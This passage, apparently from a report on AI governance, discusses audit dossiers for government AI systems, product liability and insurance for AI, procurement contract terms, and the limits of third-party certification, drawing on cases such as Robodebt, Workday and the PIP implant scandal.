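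Each agency would keep a dossier on every important system. It would record what the system decides, whether staff ever overrule it, how often it errs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail and who is responsible. If an update substantially changed the results, for example by raising the share of disability claims that the agency refuses, the agency would have to announce and explain the change. If an agency did all this and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that its use of the technology was reasonable, and they would be more sceptical of agencies that did not.

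Caputo prefers this to asking agencies to explain each AI-assisted decision, because an agency can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its answer. A claimant could defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not by objecting to AI in general. If a vendor said the material was secret, the court could let the claimant's experts see it in confidence.

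MiDAS would have failed under this scheme, since any honest measurement of its error rate would have exposed it. A technical audit might have passed Robodebt, because its arithmetic was correct and its fault was legal, although judges would still have had to decide for themselves what the law allowed. The scheme could also have missed Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, which followed a change in the law rather than in the software. Agencies would therefore also need a duty to recheck their systems when the law changes.

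The proposal requires more auditors than now exist. Caputo would combine teams inside each agency with outside bodies, such as Congress's Government Accountability Office, and a central review of the most consequential systems. He admits that the outside bodies need more technical staff, but the federal government is cutting its expert workforce. If courts adopted the presumption before the auditors were ready, agencies could win cases because of their paperwork. A person who has lost a disability benefit can rarely hire an expert to challenge that paperwork.

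Remedies are difficult too. Cancelling every decision a faulty system has made could leave millions of people unsure where they stand, including many whom the fault never affected. Caputo would often have the court send the matter back to the agency for repair, but accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system has systematically refused people who qualified. No court has adopted the scheme, so there is no evidence of how it would work. Caputo says it would be refuted if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add more procedure.

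### Liability and insurance

Private companies can also be liable for damages, which can far exceed a regulator's fines. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance software. That is more than a hundred times what Cruise paid in penalties. Tesla said it would appeal.

Liability can create demand for audits. Suppose an operator has a 2 per cent chance each year of a fault that does $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $200,000. An outside audit costs $60,000 and halves the chance, which reduces the expected loss by $100,000 a year. An operator that must pay for all the harm should therefore buy the audit. But if victims can discover and prove only a tenth of the harm, the audit saves the operator just $10,000, so it has no financial reason to buy one.

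From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that makes some claims easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to show that the developer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not help someone who is wrongly denied a loan, a job or a benefit.

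Such people have to use other laws. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, after more than a hundred employers turned him down. Many of them used Workday's software. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday itself might be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let other applicants over 40 join the claim. The ruling matters because each employer sees only its own rejections, while Workday could look for a pattern across all the employers that use its software.

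An insurer that expects to pay for such claims has a reason to check a system before covering it, but many would rather avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Specialists are starting to cover the risk instead. Armilla, a Canadian company, sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. Losses from a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 per cent might qualify. The insurer needs a reliable measurement of the original performance, so the system is tested as part of the sale.

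The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. In 2026 it announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Companies can now pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check how a firm protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the package includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. Quarterly testing suits changing software much better than a yearly audit, although a developer may still release several updates between tests.

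Insurers that lose money on badly tested agents have a reason to be strict that the pollution auditors in Gujarat lacked. Insurers also hoped to improve computer security, but *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the British research institute RUSI, found that cyber insurance had done little to improve companies' practices. Cover for AI agents is too new to have a comparable record. Its prices are partly guesswork, and a fault in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

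### Purchasing and the risk of a false shield

Customers can demand some of the same things without waiting for a court or an insurer. A hospital or city that buys AI can insist on access to logs, the right to have the system audited and notice of updates, and can refuse to renew the contract if a fault remains. Caputo recommends such terms for government agencies, along with the right to move their data to another vendor, because an agency that cannot switch vendors has little power to object. But a small business renting the same model for a few hundred euros a month will have to accept the standard contract.

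Busy customers often ask for a certificate instead. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, warns that an examiner may have helped to design the controls it later approves, or may have agreed to leave the main risks out of its tests. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether either happened. The developer can still show the certificate to a court as proof that it took care, and the buyer can show it to anyone who asks why they chose that product.

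European courts have already had to decide whether a certifier is liable for failing to detect a manufacturer's fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the unapproved silicone beforehand. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, but had to act if they saw evidence that something was wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV, but an appeal court in Paris found the firm negligent in 2021.

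The EU now requires surprise visits to makers of medical devices. AI certifiers could similarly sample an agent's live work without warning. Their certificates could name the version they tested and lapse when the developer changes it substantially. Making certifiers liable for careless work would give them a reason to check properly, though some would respond by charging more, certifying fewer systems or writing narrower reports.
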